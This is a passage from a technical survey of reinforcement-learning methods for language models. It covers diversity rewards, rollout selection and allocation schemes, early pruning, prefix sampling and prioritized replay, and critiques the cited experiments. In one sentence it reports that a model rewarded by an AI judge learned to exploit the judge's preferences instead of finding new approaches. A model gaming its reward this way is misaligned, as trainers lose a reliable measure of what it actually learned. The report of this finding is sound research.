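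Chen, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Post-Training Large Language Models for Diverse High-Quality Responses*, compared the two measures by training a model to recommend a city to visit. They used each measure as part of the reward, not to select rollouts. In 100 recommendations, the model trained without a diversity term kept repeating one city, and the one trained with average distance mostly alternated between two. The model trained with the determinant recommended the widest range of cities.

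### Rewarding diversity changes the objective

The method in the city experiment, DQO, adds a diversity term to the expected reward:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{i=1}^{k} r(y_i) + \alpha \log\det L(y_1,\dots,y_k)\Big].$$

In practice, DQO adds 1 to each diagonal entry of $L$, because otherwise the logarithm goes to minus infinity when two responses are identical. The weight $\alpha$ sets how much reward to give up for variety. This objective rewards unusual responses even if they don't help solve the task.

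In *Breaking Winner-Takes-All*, Chen, Liang and colleagues (2026) try to avoid this with GCPO, a method that redistributes the existing reward among correct rollouts. GCPO multiplies each rollout's embedding by the rollout's reward, so wrong answers add no volume. It then gives each correct rollout a share of the total reward according to its *Shapley value*, the average amount the rollout adds to a set's value over all the orders in which the set could be assembled.

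Suppose there are three correct rollouts, two with identical embeddings and one unrelated to them. If a set's value is $\log\det(I+L)$, the two copies together contribute $\log 3$, or 0.55 each, and the third contributes $\log 2 \approx 0.69$. Rescaling these contributions to a total of 3 gives rewards of 0.92, 0.92 and 1.16.

The new rewards have the same total but change the update. If these three rollouts are the whole group, ordinary GRPO makes no update because every answer is correct. With the new rewards, the advantages are −0.71, −0.71 and +1.41, so the update makes a correct solution less likely because it appeared twice. GRPO divides by the standard deviation, so the advantages would be the same however small the difference between the rewards.

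FastRL can't do this. It leaves advantages unchanged, so repetition never turns a positive advantage into a negative one, and FastRL still gets no update from a group whose rollouts all have the same reward. Discarding a repeated solution only reduces how much training reinforces it. Selection can still change the expected gradient, but it gives no rollout a bonus for being different.

Two other methods change the weight of rollouts instead of discarding any. *DRA-GRPO* lowers the reward of completions that resemble the rest of the group. Lochab and colleagues' method, UCPO, penalizes uneven probabilities among correct solutions. In the update, this moves some of the correct solutions' total advantage to the less probable ones. UCPO raised average pass@64 by 3.5 to 4.8 points over GRPO on three models, while pass@1 fell by two points on one and hardly changed on the others.

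A trainer can also increase variety without changing the rewards or the selection. *Diversifying RLVR Rollouts via First-Token Exploration* (2026) makes rollouts begin with different tokens. The groups were more varied throughout training, although the objective rewarded only verified success.

### A different method or different words?

All these methods depend on how they measure difference. In *Are We Measuring Strategy or Phrasing?*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested common measures against human judgement. They showed annotators 80 pairs of correct solutions to MATH problems and asked whether the two solutions in each pair used the same underlying approach. The annotators agreed with each other on 80% of the pairs.

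Measures based on overlapping word pairs or embeddings made errors in both directions. Whatever their method, correct solutions share a lot of text, such as the restated problem and the answer format, which can hide a real difference in approach. On the median problem, 61% of the words overlapped. Conversely, changing only local wording or notation, such as writing $y=mx+b$ as $mx-y+b=0$, was enough to make solutions with the same approach look further apart than solutions with different approaches.

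FastRL's overlap test may discard a response with a new method because most of the text is standard setup. It may also keep a repeat of an old method because the wording is unusual. Different wording produces a different gradient, but much of that difference may be noise unrelated to success. A rule that keeps the most unusual correct responses could therefore favour rambling or oddly worded ones.

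UCPO has a similar problem. Its theory treats all solutions that use the same strategy as one item, but its formula uses the probability of each text. Two texts of several hundred tokens can easily differ in probability by a factor of a million, even if they use the same strategy. Unless the program rescales these probabilities, almost all the redistributed weight goes to the least probable text.

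Lee and colleagues also checked whether rewarding diversity preserved different approaches. They used GPT-5.2 to group solutions by approach, and its judgements matched the human labels on 85% of the pairs. The table gives the average number of approaches among 16 correct solutions. The DIVER method rewards differences in either wording or equations.

| Training | Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
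| None | 2.30 | 1.96 |
| GRPO | 1.79 | 1.76 |
| DQO | 1.85 | 1.51 |
| DIVER, rewarding different wording | 1.52 | 1.52 |
| DIVER, rewarding different equations | 1.88 | 1.57 |

On the 7B model, all three diversity rewards left the model with fewer approaches than plain GRPO did. Rewarding GPT-5.2's judgement directly also failed, because the model learned to exploit the judge's preferences instead of finding new approaches.

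Using such a judge only to select rollouts might reduce this risk, since its verdicts would not add to any response's reward. Some risk would remain, because correct responses that the judge wrongly labels as new would survive selection more often and so get more reinforcement. Judging every group would also take far longer than counting shared word sequences, and could use up much of the time that selection saves.

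## Dropping uninformative groups and sampling uncertain prompts more

When all of a prompt's rollouts have the same reward, choosing among them by reward or content doesn't help. A trainer can only replace the group, skip the prompt next time, or change how many rollouts the prompt gets. The last two options can also reduce sampling.

### Replacing zero-variance groups

DAPO, which Yu and colleagues published in March 2025, includes a step called *dynamic sampling*. The program samples a full group of responses for each prompt, discards the groups whose rewards are all equal, and draws new prompts until the batch has the planned number of groups with differing rewards.

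Discarding groups wastes all their rollouts. If a fraction $\Phi$ of groups are mixed, filling a batch with $B$ groups of $n$ rollouts takes about $Bn/\Phi$ rollouts. If all prompts have the same success rate and each group has eight rollouts, the number of rollouts needed depends on that rate as follows.

| Success rate | Chance of a mixed group | Rollouts sampled per group kept |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 99% | 8.1 |
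| 25% or 75% | 90% | 8.9 |
| 10% or 90% | 57% | 14 |
| 5% or 95% | 34% | 24 |
| 1% or 99% | 8% | 104 |

At a success rate of 5%, about two thirds of the sampling is wasted. *Early Verdicts, Better Budgets* (Nomand, Voss and colleagues, 2026) reports that only about 26% of groups contained both correct and incorrect responses when training a 1.5-billion-parameter and a three-billion-parameter model. Dynamic sampling took about four times as many rollouts as ordinary GRPO. After 300 updates, the smaller model averaged 54.0% on five mathematics benchmarks with dynamic sampling and 46.5% with GRPO.

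That comparison favors dynamic sampling because it gives both methods the same number of updates. A discarded group would have added nothing to the gradient, so the update is the same as one from a larger ordinary batch, apart from its overall scale. Dynamic sampling therefore makes each update less noisy, but the model doesn't learn more from each rollout.

Dynamic sampling makes most sense when updates take a lot of compute and sampling takes little. Kim and colleagues tested a version of DAPO that sampled three times as many prompts as it needed and filtered out the zero-variance groups. In six of eight settings, it needed 1.2 to 2.6 times as many rollouts as GRPO to reach a target accuracy, and in the other two it never reached the target.

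### Skipping prompts that gave no signal before

GRESO, which Zheng and colleagues published in June 2025, is designed to avoid sampling the groups that dynamic sampling would discard. As Nguyen and colleagues explain, it skips each prompt with a probability that depends on how many consecutive zero-variance groups the prompt has recently produced. Because the skipping is random, GRESO still samples some of these prompts and can detect when the model has begun to solve them.

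How soon the program detects this depends on how often it skips the prompt. Suppose each further zero-variance group halved the chance of sampling the prompt. After three in a row, the program would sample it once in eight passes through the training data on average, and many training runs are shorter than that. One zero-variance group is also weak evidence that a prompt is uninformative. At a success rate of 10%, a group of eight has no correct answer 43% of the time, even though the prompt is useful.

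GRESO also needs results from earlier passes, so it can't skip any prompts in the first pass. *Learning as Reasoning Unfolds* argues that this is a serious drawback because the first pass can account for about 80% of the final improvement. That figure is for models with 1.5 billion and 3 billion parameters trained on MATH.

In the paper's comparison on four models, GRESO with the same number of rollouts as GRPO was 0.8 to 1.1 points less accurate on three models and 0.1 points more accurate on the fourth. With about twice as many rollouts, it was 0.2 to 1.2 points more accurate than GRPO on all four. But the comparison put GRESO at a disadvantage, because three of the models trained for two passes and the other for only one, which left little or no history for GRESO to use.

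### Predicting success rates to reduce noise

VIP (Variance-Informed Predictive allocation), a method by Nguyen and colleagues, divides a fixed number of rollouts among all the prompts in a batch, based on each prompt's predicted success rate.

The predictions come from a *Gaussian process*, a statistical model in which similar inputs tend to have similar values. A small text encoder turns each prompt into a vector of 384 numbers, and the Gaussian process predicts the log-odds of success from these vectors. After each training step, VIP sets the prediction for each prompt it has just sampled to the observed log-odds, then adjusts the predictions for the other prompts according to their similarity to the sampled ones. VIP can therefore make predictions for prompts the model has never attempted.

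The program next chooses the numbers of rollouts that minimize the total gradient noise. With REINFORCE leave-one-out, the noise from prompt $q$ is proportional to $p_q(1-p_q)/(n_q-1)$. If no prompt hits the method's upper or lower limit, the best allocation satisfies

$$n_q - 1 \;\propto\; \sqrt{\hat p_q(1-\hat p_q)},$$

where $\hat p_q$ is the predicted success rate. If two prompts have success rates of 50% and 10% and share 16 rollouts, they get 10 and 6. With rates of 50% and 2%, they get 12 and 4. Because of the square root, the allocation is less lopsided than the variances.

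Noise is a reasonable guide for dividing rollouts among the prompts in a fixed batch, though a poor one for choosing which prompts to train on. With a leave-one-out baseline, the number of rollouts doesn't change a prompt's expected gradient, so extra rollouts only reduce the noise. When the baseline is the group mean, a single rollout would have no noise but also no signal. VIP avoids this by giving every prompt at least three rollouts.

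Nguyen and colleagues trained three models with two algorithms and two rollout budgets, then tested them on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025, which have only 30 problems each. VIP raised average single-attempt accuracy in 19 of the 24 comparisons and lowered it in three, with an average gain of about 2.1 points. The largest gain was on AIME 2024, where Qwen2.5-Math-7B, trained with the leave-one-out algorithm and the larger budget, scored 14.8% with an even allocation and 21.8% with VIP. The even allocation scored 18.0% with half as many rollouts, so part of that gain may come from an unusually poor baseline run.

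The prediction and allocation added only about 1% to the training time. Over 55 training steps, the Gaussian process predicted success rates more accurately than a moving average or ridge regression did. A remaining weakness is that VIP treats each observed success rate as the true rate. If none of eight rollouts is correct, it records a success rate close to zero, although the true rate could easily be 10%. The prompt will then probably get few rollouts next time, unless rollouts for similar prompts have succeeded more often in the meantime.

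### Sampling in rounds

*Learning as Reasoning Unfolds* avoids predictions from old results by sampling in rounds within each training step. Its method, VIGOR (Variance Guided Online Rollout allocation), rests on the bound that links gradient size to reward variance. The program

1. samples two rollouts for every prompt in the batch,
2. ranks the prompts by the variance of their rewards so far,
3. keeps the top half and samples twice as many new rollouts for each as in the previous round, and
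4. repeats the ranking and sampling until it has completed four rounds.

Half of the prompts end up with 2 rollouts, a quarter with 6, an eighth with 14, and an eighth with 30. The average is 8, the same as in the GRPO baseline. The update uses all the rollouts, including those for prompts that dropped out early.

The first ranking is crude because a prompt's two rewards are either equal or different. They are equal half of the time for a prompt with a 50% success rate, and 82% of the time for one with a 10% rate. Whether a prompt with equal rewards continues depends on how the program breaks ties. But a prompt dropped by chance is ranked again the next time it comes up, using new rewards from the current model. About 20% of the rollouts in each update still belonged to zero-variance groups.

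VIGOR may also change how much each prompt counts. If the training program averages over all the rollouts in a batch, a prompt with 30 rollouts has 15 times the weight of one with two, before accounting for differences in advantages. The extra rollouts then make the prompt's gradient less noisy and more influential, so VIGOR's gains may come partly from the weighting.

VIGOR needed 2.3 times fewer rollouts than GRPO on Qwen2.5-3B, and its best checkpoints were 0.5 to 1.3 points more accurate than GRPO's across four models. When used to train Qwen3-8B to write code, it matched GRPO's final result with 1.49 times fewer rollouts. With further training, the model completely solved 45.7% of the problems, compared with 44.0% for GRPO, averaged over three runs. The rounds added little sampling time when batches were large enough to keep the GPUs busy.

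With 32 rollouts per prompt, GRPO needed 2.77 times as many rollouts as VIGOR, and PODS needed 5.34 times as many. If both comparisons used the same target, PODS needed nearly twice as many rollouts as GRPO, which is plausible because PODS generates rollouts that it then leaves out of the update.

#### One larger test round

Kim and colleagues' method, Pilot-Commit, uses a single test round. It samples 16 rollouts for each of 384 prompts, keeps up to 128 prompts with intermediate success rates, and samples 48 more rollouts for each prompt it keeps. Its estimates are much better than VIGOR's first ones, but the test round uses half of the sampling.

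With 64 rollouts per prompt, each Pilot-Commit step samples 1.5 times as many rollouts as a GRPO step. But Pilot-Commit needed fewer rollouts in total to reach the target accuracies. With groups of 64 or 128, GRPO needed 1.5 to 1.9 times as many. With groups of 16, eight rollouts per group had to go to the test round, so each step took twice as many rollouts as GRPO, and GRPO's total was only 1 to 1.4 times as large as Pilot-Commit's. The test round is therefore useful mainly when a trainer wants large groups anyway.

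### Stopping a group early

SARA (Sequential Adaptive Rollout Allocation), which Nomand and colleagues introduced, also decides from the current model's rollouts. Once a group contains one success and one failure, it can't become a zero-variance group, so the program keeps it. If all the outcomes so far are the same, the program estimates the chance that the full group will be mixed. It starts by treating every success rate from 0 to 1 as equally likely. After $j$ identical outcomes in a planned group of $n$, the chance of a mixed group is

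$$\frac{n-j}{n+1}.$$

For a group of eight, this is 67% after two identical outcomes, 56% after three and 44% after four. Nomand and colleagues set the threshold at 45%, so the program stops sampling the prompt after four identical outcomes and uses the remaining rollouts on a new one.

This rule drops some groups that would have become mixed, and it drops a larger share of them when one outcome is rare. The share is 12% at a 50% success rate, 40% at 10%, and 48% at 2%. On hard prompts, the dropped groups are those with a rare success late in the sample, and such successes have the highest leverage.

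Nomand and colleagues report that SARA used 22% fewer rollouts than dynamic sampling but was 0.7 to 0.8 points less accurate. DPS, a method that predicts difficulty from past results, came within 0.2 points of SARA's accuracy with less than a third of its rollouts, so there is little reason to use SARA alone. Using DPS to choose prompts and SARA to stop groups early gave the best accuracy, 0.8 to 0.9 points above dynamic sampling with 67% fewer rollouts.

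SARA's results need independent confirmation. On the number game Countdown, its reported gains with four different training algorithms were all exactly 3.3 points on one test set and 4.6 on the other, and separate training runs almost never agree that closely.

### Giving more rollouts to groups that are still one-sided

When a prompt's first few rollouts are all wrong, SARA and VIGOR usually stop sampling it, while AdaRoll-GRPO keeps sampling it. Moradi Kalarde, Toroghi and colleagues argue in *Bayes-Adaptive MDPs for Rollout Allocation to Enhance GRPO Training* (2026) that hard prompts often need more attempts before they give any signal. Llama 3.2 3B needed at least eight attempts to get its first correct answer on more than 28% of the MATH training questions.

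AdaRoll-GRPO allocates a batch's rollouts one at a time. Like SARA, it starts each step by treating all success rates as equally likely. Let $\alpha_j$ and $\beta_j$ be one more than the numbers of successes and failures so far on prompt $j$. The estimated chance that the next rollout succeeds is $\hat p_j = \alpha_j/(\alpha_j+\beta_j)$. The value of any record of successes and failures is then

$$V(\alpha,\beta) = \max_j \big[\,\hat p_j\,V(\alpha+e_j,\beta) + (1-\hat p_j)\,V(\alpha,\beta+e_j)\,\big],$$

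where $e_j$ adds one to prompt $j$'s count. When the rollouts run out, the value is the lowest reward variance of any prompt in the batch. A program works backwards from there, finds the best prompt to sample for every possible record, and stores the choices in a table before training starts. Moradi Kalarde and colleagues call this a Bayes-adaptive decision process because the estimated chances change with each result.

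In an example of the policy, four prompts share 16 rollouts. Two prompts each have a success and a failure after two rollouts, and get no more. The other two get five and seven rollouts in total.

The table grows from about 735,000 possible records for four prompts sharing 16 rollouts to about 27 quadrillion for eight prompts sharing 64, so a trainer would have to divide an ordinary batch into small sets. Each choice also depends on the previous result, so the program can't sample a set's rollouts in parallel. The comparisons with GRPO use equal numbers of rollouts and don't account for the extra time this takes.

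AdaRoll-GRPO improved accuracy in all 42 comparisons across four models, four datasets and three versions of GRPO. The average gain over plain GRPO was 4.2 points. This figure probably overstates the gain somewhat, because Moradi Kalarde and colleagues chose the method's objective from six candidates by comparing final test accuracy on the same datasets. The largest gain, 11.2 points, was on CoLoTa, a commonsense test. Its scores are all multiples of 1/170, which suggests that it has 170 questions and that each score has a standard error of about 3.5 points.

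VIGOR and AdaRoll-GRPO both report gains over an even allocation, although they give the extra rollouts to different prompts. No experiment compares them directly. If $\nabla z$ is similar across prompts, a rollout on a prompt with a 50% success rate carries more signal than one on a prompt with a 10% success rate, which favors VIGOR. Two other facts favor AdaRoll-GRPO: each extra rollout on the same prompt reduces the noise by less, and a one-sided group contributes nothing until it becomes mixed.

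### What happens when the model changes

With 0/1 rewards, using a prompt's earlier rewards to decide whether to keep sampling it changes only how much that prompt counts in the gradient. Randomly choosing among responses with the same reward has the same kind of effect. The methods differ more in how accurate their predictions are.

| Method | What it has to predict | Evidence it uses | Main failure |
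|---|---|---|---|
| Dynamic sampling | Nothing | Full groups from the current model | Pays for every group it discards |
| GRESO | Whether the next group will have zero variance | The prompt's earlier groups | Skips prompts that the model has since begun to solve |
| VIP | The current success rate | Earlier results on this prompt and similar ones | Divides the rollouts by outdated rates |
| VIGOR | Which prompts have high reward variance | Two or more rollouts from the current model | Drops useful prompts through bad luck |
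| SARA | Whether the full group will be mixed | Up to four identical outcomes from the current model | Drops groups with a late, rare outcome |
| AdaRoll-GRPO | Where the next rollout will help most | This step's rollouts | Spends rollouts on prompts the model can't solve |

GRESO and VIP rely on earlier results, so they can misjudge prompts whose success rate changes suddenly. *What Drives the Zero-to-One Jump* (2026) reports that hard prompts often produce only wrong answers for many steps and then abruptly become solvable. Until then the rewards are all zero, so they can't show which unsolved prompts are close to becoming solvable. A method that uses only rewards can only retry these prompts occasionally.

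Success rates can also fall. Pilot-Commit stops sampling a prompt in later passes once all its test rollouts are correct. With eight test rollouts, this happens 43% of the time for a prompt with a 90% success rate. If the model later gets worse at that prompt, Pilot-Commit won't detect it. VIGOR, SARA and AdaRoll-GRPO avoid outdated predictions by starting again at every step, but they also discard all earlier information about the prompt.

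### Problems the model never solves

The main objection to all these methods except AdaRoll-GRPO is that they neglect the hardest problems. Favoring problems with success rates near 50% leaves few rollouts for a problem that the model solves once in a thousand attempts. The model may then keep improving on problems it can already partly solve without learning to solve the hardest ones.

Noukhovitch (2026), in *Learning to Solve Hard Problems in RL for LLMs*, found this pattern in the training of Olmo 3.1 RL-Zero Math, a seven-billion-parameter model from the family introduced in *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025). He grouped the 30 questions of AIME 2025 by the model's success rate before reinforcement learning. The hard questions were those it failed in all 32 attempts. He split the rest evenly into a medium set, with an average success rate of 3.8%, and an easy set, with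 22.7%.

Average accuracy rose, but most of the gain came from the easy questions. At the end of training, most of the hard questions were still unsolved after 32 attempts. Noukhovitch calls this the Matthew Effect, after the saying that the rich get richer.

Part of the effect could come from measuring progress by accuracy. If training had raised the log-odds of success by 2 on every question, the easy questions would have gone from 22.7% to 68%, the medium ones from 3.8% to 23%, and a question with a success rate of 0.1% to only 0.7%. The model would probably still fail that last question in all 32 attempts. Equal progress on the log-odds scale would therefore look much like a Matthew Effect. The AIME questions also served as a test, so the result doesn't directly show how the choice of training prompts affected the outcome.

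*On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* (2026) also found that reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards mainly improves results on easy problems that the model can already solve. But training on hard problems helped the model solve some it previously couldn't and raised pass@k. When this training went on for long, the model lost the ability to solve some easy problems and its single-attempt accuracy fell.

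*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) tracked problems that the starting model failed in all 256 attempts. Ordinary training made some of them solvable, but the model later lost the ability to solve some of these, along with some problems it could solve at the start. Overall pass@256 could therefore fall even while the model was learning to solve new problems, so neglecting easy prompts also has a drawback.

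### Getting a signal from hard problems

The simplest remedy is to sample hard problems more, but this is very inefficient. At a success rate of 0.1%, it takes 1,000 rollouts on average to get one success. Under the earlier assumptions of equal noise and equal $\nabla z$, those 1,000 rollouts provide about as much signal as four rollouts on a prompt with a 50% success rate. A grader that accepts even 1% of wrong answers would also produce about ten false successes for each true one. Heavy sampling is worthwhile only if solving the hard problem has benefits well beyond its immediate signal, such as teaching the model a method it can use elsewhere.

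Noukhovitch proposes a remedy called Never Give Up and applies it to mathematics and code. His discussion of it also covers asynchronous training.

Another approach is to make hard questions easier during training. *Nudging the Boundaries of LLM Reasoning* (2025) adds a hint to the end of a question when every rollout in its group is wrong. The model can write the hints itself, but hints from a stronger model worked better. The most effective hints named the knowledge needed to solve the problem without giving the answer or detailed steps.

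*Unlocking the Unsolvable* (2026) trains only on problems that the model failed in all 64 attempts. It gives the model part of a stronger model's solution to continue, so that some attempts succeed and others fail. A related approach starts new attempts from the opening of an earlier rollout.

With a hint or partial solution, the model gets both right and wrong answers to a problem it would otherwise have gotten only wrong, and GRPO can learn from the difference. This training raises the success rate with help, but it teaches the model to solve the original problem only if what it learns carries over to attempts without help.

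RL-ZVP leaves the problem unchanged and gives zero-variance groups a substitute signal based on the model's uncertainty about each token. *Learning as Reasoning Unfolds* compared it with GRPO on four models, and it was slightly more accurate on two and slightly less accurate on the other two. The substitute signal adds no information about how to solve the problem, because the rewards still don't distinguish one wrong answer from another.

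## Stopping rollouts early and reusing old ones

Most of the methods so far start each rollout from the prompt alone, let it finish, and train on it in only one training step. ARRoL stops some rollouts before they finish. Prefix sampling starts new rollouts from part of an old one, and rollout-level replay trains on old rollouts again.

### ARRoL: predicting success after 512 tokens

*Prune as You Generate* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) introduced ARRoL to save sampling time as well as update time. The model starts 16 rollouts per prompt. When one reaches 512 tokens, a small two-layer network called the quality head scores how likely it is to end in a correct answer. The head takes as input the model's hidden state, the vector from which the model computes its next-token probabilities.

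The head trains alongside the model, using the rewards of finished rollouts as labels. Its gradient doesn't reach the main model, so learning to predict success doesn't change what the model writes.

On 4,000 rollouts from Qwen3-4B, the head's scores correlated better with correctness than the model's own confidence did, though confidence would be a simpler predictor. Confidence can be low when the model usefully rechecks its work, and high on text full of formulas even when the reasoning is wrong. The head's correlation with correctness levelled off at about 512 tokens, so waiting longer would have improved the prediction little.

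Raw scores can drift during training. The program therefore sorts recent finished rollouts into 128 bins by score and counts the successes in each. If 30 of the last 100 rollouts in a bin succeeded, a new rollout in that bin gets an estimated success probability $q_i$ of about 30%. With the settings in the main experiments, it then survives with probability

$$s_i = \mathrm{clip}\big(0.5 + \delta + 0.5\,(0.5 - q_i),\; s_{\min},\; s_{\max}\big),$$

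where $\delta$ keeps the average survival rate at one half and $s_{\min}$ gives every rollout some chance of finishing.

This formula favors likely failures over likely successes on every prompt, which moves easy groups closer to an even split of successes and failures but moves hard groups further from one. If $\delta$ is zero, a rollout with $q_i=0.8$ survives 35% of the time and one with $q_i=0.2$ survives 65% of the time. In a group with twelve rollouts at $q_i=0.8$ and four at $q_i=0.2$, the expected share of successes falls from 65% to 57%. In a group with four at $q_i=0.8$ and twelve at $q_i=0.2$, it falls from 35% to 29%.

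Under the theory in the same paper, the program should do the opposite on hard prompts and end likely failures. The measurements don't match the formula either. During training of Qwen3-4B, 40% of rollouts were correct with ARRoL, compared with 32% when the program ended rollouts at random. Either the code uses a different rule, or the model trained with ARRoL had become better at the problems.

ARRoL's theoretical guarantee covers removing only one rollout from a group, but ARRoL removes about half. The guarantee is also loose. For a group of 16, even with perfect probability estimates, it allows the share of successes to be 35 percentage points further from 50% than the best removal would make it on average.

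### Where the time goes

Ending a rollout saves little if its place on the GPU stays empty. ARRoL makes the decision inside vLLM, the program that generates the text, which drops the rollout from its pool of active requests and gives the capacity to others. The training program then repacks the survivors into full batches. A training step of Qwen3-1.7B took the following times:

| Phase | GRPO | ARRoL | Speed-up |
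|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling | 106.8 s | 73.0 s | 1.46 |
| Computing log probabilities | 18.4 s | 10.0 s | 1.84 |
| Update | 63.1 s | 30.3 s | 2.08 |

Sampling gains the least because no rollout can be stopped before it reaches 512 tokens. The saving should grow with response length, and there is no saving on responses that finish before that point.

Across three Qwen3 models and Llama 3.2 1B, training was 1.6 to 1.7 times as fast as with GRPO, and average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks rose by 2.3 to 2.9 points. Much of that rise comes from very few problems. For Qwen3-8B, 97% of it comes from solving five more AIME problems at least once in 16 attempts. On the three larger benchmarks, the average gain was 1.0 points for Qwen3-1.7B, 0.05 for Qwen3-4B, 0.2 for Qwen3-8B and 2.6 for Llama.

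Random pruning, which also halves the group, left Qwen3-4B 1.4 points below GRPO on those three benchmarks, while ARRoL matched GRPO. (The paper labels the columns AMC and AIME, but ARRoL's scores in them are the same as its scores on the larger benchmarks.) ARRoL therefore seems to make training faster at about the same accuracy, and its predictor seems to prevent the small loss in accuracy seen with random pruning.

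### When the predictor is wrong

The head's predictions were right about 80% of the time. This is a modest result on a hard training set, because if 32% of rollouts are correct, always predicting failure is right 68% of the time. A head could also reach high accuracy by detecting hard prompts. It would then give every rollout in a group a similar score, and pruning within the group would be close to random.

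Some evidence suggests that the head does more than that. Xu, Chen and colleagues used its scores to weight votes among 32 answers to the same problem. With this method, Qwen3-4B got 82.5% on AMC, a set of 40 competition problems, compared with 72.5% with an ordinary majority vote. But those answers were complete, so the test doesn't show how well the head compares unfinished ones.

Some errors only add noise. If the program stops the only rollout in a group that would have succeeded, the group's rewards have zero variance and the rest of its sampling is wasted.

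Errors that depend on style are more harmful. For example, a correct solution may spend its first 512 tokens on an approach it later abandons. If the head gives such slow solutions a 30% chance of success and quick ones 80%, a rule that protects likely successes, as hard prompts require, would keep 40% of the slow solutions and 65% of the quick ones. Quick solutions would get 1.6 times as much reinforcement per rollout sampled, even if both kinds were equally reliable. As with FastRL, the expected update could then point away from $\nabla p$. The printed formula instead favours the slow solutions.

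The head also gets no label for a rollout that the program stops early, so if the solution was sound, the head can't learn that directly. The minimum survival probability limits this problem because some rollouts of every kind still finish.

#### What to do with an unfinished rollout

ARRoL leaves stopped rollouts out of the update. Gholipour and colleagues point out that other methods treat the stop as an outcome with its own reward. *Process Reward Informed Tree Rollout for Effective Multi-Turn RL* (2026) compared the two choices on software tasks, using scores for intermediate steps to decide which branches to prune. With one of its two scoring methods, the model resolved 26.0% of the tasks when pruned branches stayed in the group and 23.4% when they didn't. Pruned branches can provide contrast within the group if they are actually bad.

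Early stopping is riskier for agents because they act over many steps, and a late action can decide the outcome. *Divergent Paths* (2026) stops agent rollouts only when its predictor's confidence is high, and runs some in each group to completion. *Selective Rollout* (2026) stops a whole group when its partial rollouts differ too little, then drops it from the update. This avoids making up a reward for unfinished rollouts, but loses the training signal from groups whose rollouts would have diverged later.

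### Prefix sampling: a head start or a handicap

Zhu and colleagues, whose *Rollout Pass-Rate Control* also lists the quantities that peak at a 50% success rate, change the difficulty of a task by changing where the model starts. Their method, prefix sampling, begins with an ordinary group of eight:

| Correct rollouts | Use in the update | Further sampling |
|---|---|---|
| 0 or 8 | None | None |
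| 1 or 2 | Ordinary | A new group that continues from the opening of a correct rollout |
| 3, 4 or 5 | Ordinary | None |
| 6 or 7 | Ordinary | A new group that continues from the opening of a wrong rollout |

In one problem, the model had to find the surface area of a cube with three tunnels drilled through it. Two of eight rollouts were correct, and most of the others counted the tunnel walls twice where the tunnels cross. The program then generated eight continuations from the opening of a correct rollout, which included a warning about the overlap, and four of them were correct.

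Seven of eight rollouts correctly found that 49 of 50 students can score above the class mean, but the eighth claimed that at most half can. When the model had to continue from that claim, four continuations repeated the mistake and four rejected it.

The program adjusts the length of the replayed opening separately for groups with one, two, six and seven successes. Each length starts at half of the old rollout. If the running average of the new success rates falls outside 47% to 53%, the program changes the length by five percentage points and waits for five more updates. A longer opening makes the task easier if it comes from a correct rollout and harder if it comes from a wrong one.

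In one run, the openings from groups with a single success grew to 90% of the old rollout's length, and the model still failed about half the time. In some of those rollouts, the answer was probably still undecided at that point or had been reached by luck.

The update uses only the tokens in the new continuation, not the replayed ones. Otherwise, the good opening of a correct rollout would get a negative advantage whenever a new continuation failed. For coding agents, the program also repeats the saved actions in the software environment so that the files and tool outputs match the text.

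#### Faster, but seldom better in the end

The experiments compare prefix sampling with the same GRPO variant without it. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 real software issues.

| Model and test | Best baseline score | Best score with prefix sampling | Speed-up in reaching the baseline's level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B, SWE-bench Verified | 27.4% | 29.5% | 2.01 |
| Qwen3-32B, SWE-bench Verified | 42.6% | 42.2% | 1.55 |
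| Qwen3-4B, AIME 2025 | 66.5% | 66.2% | 1.68 |
| Qwen3-8B, AIME 2025 | 67.9% | 67.9% | 1.23 |

Zhu and colleagues also report gains of 4.7 to 10.8 points, but these compare the two methods at the step where prefix sampling peaked, when the baseline was still improving. Only the 14B model had a higher best score with prefix sampling than with the baseline. Each score averages eight evaluations of one training run, so how much scores vary between runs is unknown.

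On the 4B model, the training score levelled off after 211 steps without prefix sampling, 131 with openings fixed at half length, and 110 with adjusted lengths. Using openings only to help with hard prompts took 186 steps, so making easy prompts harder contributed a lot to the speedup.

The adjustment controls the average success rate, which can be 50% even if half of the new groups are all correct and the rest all wrong. Of the new groups, 27% had zero variance, compared with 51% of ordinary groups in the baseline run. The share with three to five successes rose from 19% to 29%, a clear improvement, but most of the new groups were still lopsided.

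#### Learning to finish, but not to begin

The success rate depends on how the model begins and how it continues. For openings $h$ of a fixed length,

$$\nabla p = \sum_h P(\text{success}\mid h)\,\nabla\pi(h) \;+\; \sum_h \pi(h)\,\nabla P(\text{success}\mid h).$$

The first sum makes good openings more likely, and the second makes success more likely after a given opening. Continuations from a replayed opening contribute only to the second, and the program, not the model, determines how often each opening occurs. If the hard part of a problem is finding the right approach, a replayed opening supplies that approach without directly teaching the model to find it. The original groups still contribute to both sums, which is a good reason to keep them in the update.

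A handicap shifts the data differently, by making the model practise recovering from a mistake it makes in only one or two attempts out of eight. This could help more generally if the model learns to check its own claims, but the experiments don't measure that separately.

### From prioritized replay to stored rollouts

Reinforcement learning has a much older way of reusing data, called experience replay, in which an agent stores its experiences and trains on them repeatedly. Schaul, Quan and colleagues (2015), in *Prioritized Experience Replay*, replayed the more surprising ones more often. Their agents played Atari games and stored single moves. The priority $u_i$ of a move was the size of its temporal-difference error, the gap between the value the network had predicted and a new estimate based on the reward and the next position. The chance of replaying it was

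$$P(i) = \frac{u_i^{\alpha}}{\sum_k u_k^{\alpha}}.$$

Setting $\alpha=0$ makes all moves equally likely to be replayed, and larger values make surprising moves more likely. Always replaying the most surprising move would be fragile, since a random reward can look surprising and a move with a small error might never be replayed again. Each replay recomputed the move's error, and importance weights gradually corrected for the uneven sampling. The method beat uniform replay on 41 of 49 games.

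Yoo, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Rollout-Level Advantage-Prioritized Experience Replay for GRPO*, store rollouts individually and use the absolute advantage as the priority. If only one rollout in a group of eight succeeds, its advantage is 2.65 and each failure's is −0.38. With $\alpha=0.5$, the method is 2.65 times as likely to replay the success as any one failure. If it stored whole groups, replaying the success would also mean replaying all seven failures.

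#### How stored rollouts go stale

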